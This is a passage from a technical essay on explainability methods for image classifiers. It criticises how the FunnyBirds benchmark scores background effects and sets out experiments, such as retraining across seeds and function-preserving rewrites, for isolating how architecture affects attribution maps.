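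FunnyBirds also measures how often removing a background object has little effect, which addresses the main weakness of localisation scores. But it counts an effect as small if the logit drops by less than 5%, and that percentage depends on the logits' zero point, which is arbitrary. For example, a drop from 10 to 9.6 is 4%. Subtracting 5 from every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the same drop is then from 5 to 4.6, or 8%. Two networks that always give the same probabilities could therefore get different background scores.

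Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures don't fully represent natural images, and that the correctness test treats each part separately. They also suggest that small parts may put coarse methods such as Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The study didn't test LRP on VGG16 or ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in pooling, skip connections, head and depth, so even with perfect images and scoring, comparing them couldn't show which component causes a difference in their explanations.

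### Designs that isolate a cause

Four kinds of experiment can support more specific claims.

| Design | What stays the same | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Change one component and retrain with several seeds | the other components, the data and the training recipe | the component affects the maps or their scores under this recipe |
| Rewrite a network without changing its function | every output and every gradient with respect to the pixels | the attribution rule depends on how the network is written |
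| Divide all logits by a constant | the predicted classes and the pixel ranking of a logit gradient map | the score depends on confidence |
| Compare a trained network with an untrained one | the architecture | a pattern in both does not require training |

**Retraining** a network without a component comes closest to showing whether that component makes the network harder to explain. It measures the component's total effect, including any change in what the network learns. For example, ResNet-50 has higher single-deletion scores without batch normalisation, perhaps partly because it learns a function that is easier to explain.

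Several training runs are necessary because random starting weights and the order of the images also affect the result. Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of methods barely changed between seeds, with correlations of at least 0.996. However, their networks started from existing weights, so the seeds probably affected only the final 30 epochs of extra training. Training from new random weights, as in ROAR, is a stricter test.

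Components can also interact. In the theory of shattered gradients, skip connections preserve far more gradient correlation when combined with batch normalisation than without it, so adding one component at a time could miss part of the effect. Testing every combination of pooling, skip connections, the head and batch normalisation would require 16 networks, or 80 training runs with five seeds each.

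Function-preserving rewrites take much less work and give a useful reference point for comparing LRP scores. If merging ResNet-50's batch normalisation into its convolutions changes its LRP score by more than the gap between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, that gap is poor evidence about the architectures.

Untrained networks are most useful for studying visible patterns in explanation maps, such as the high-frequency detail that Muzellec and colleagues traced to the layers. They can't show whether such a pattern makes a trained network's maps less faithful, because that depends on which pixels that network uses.
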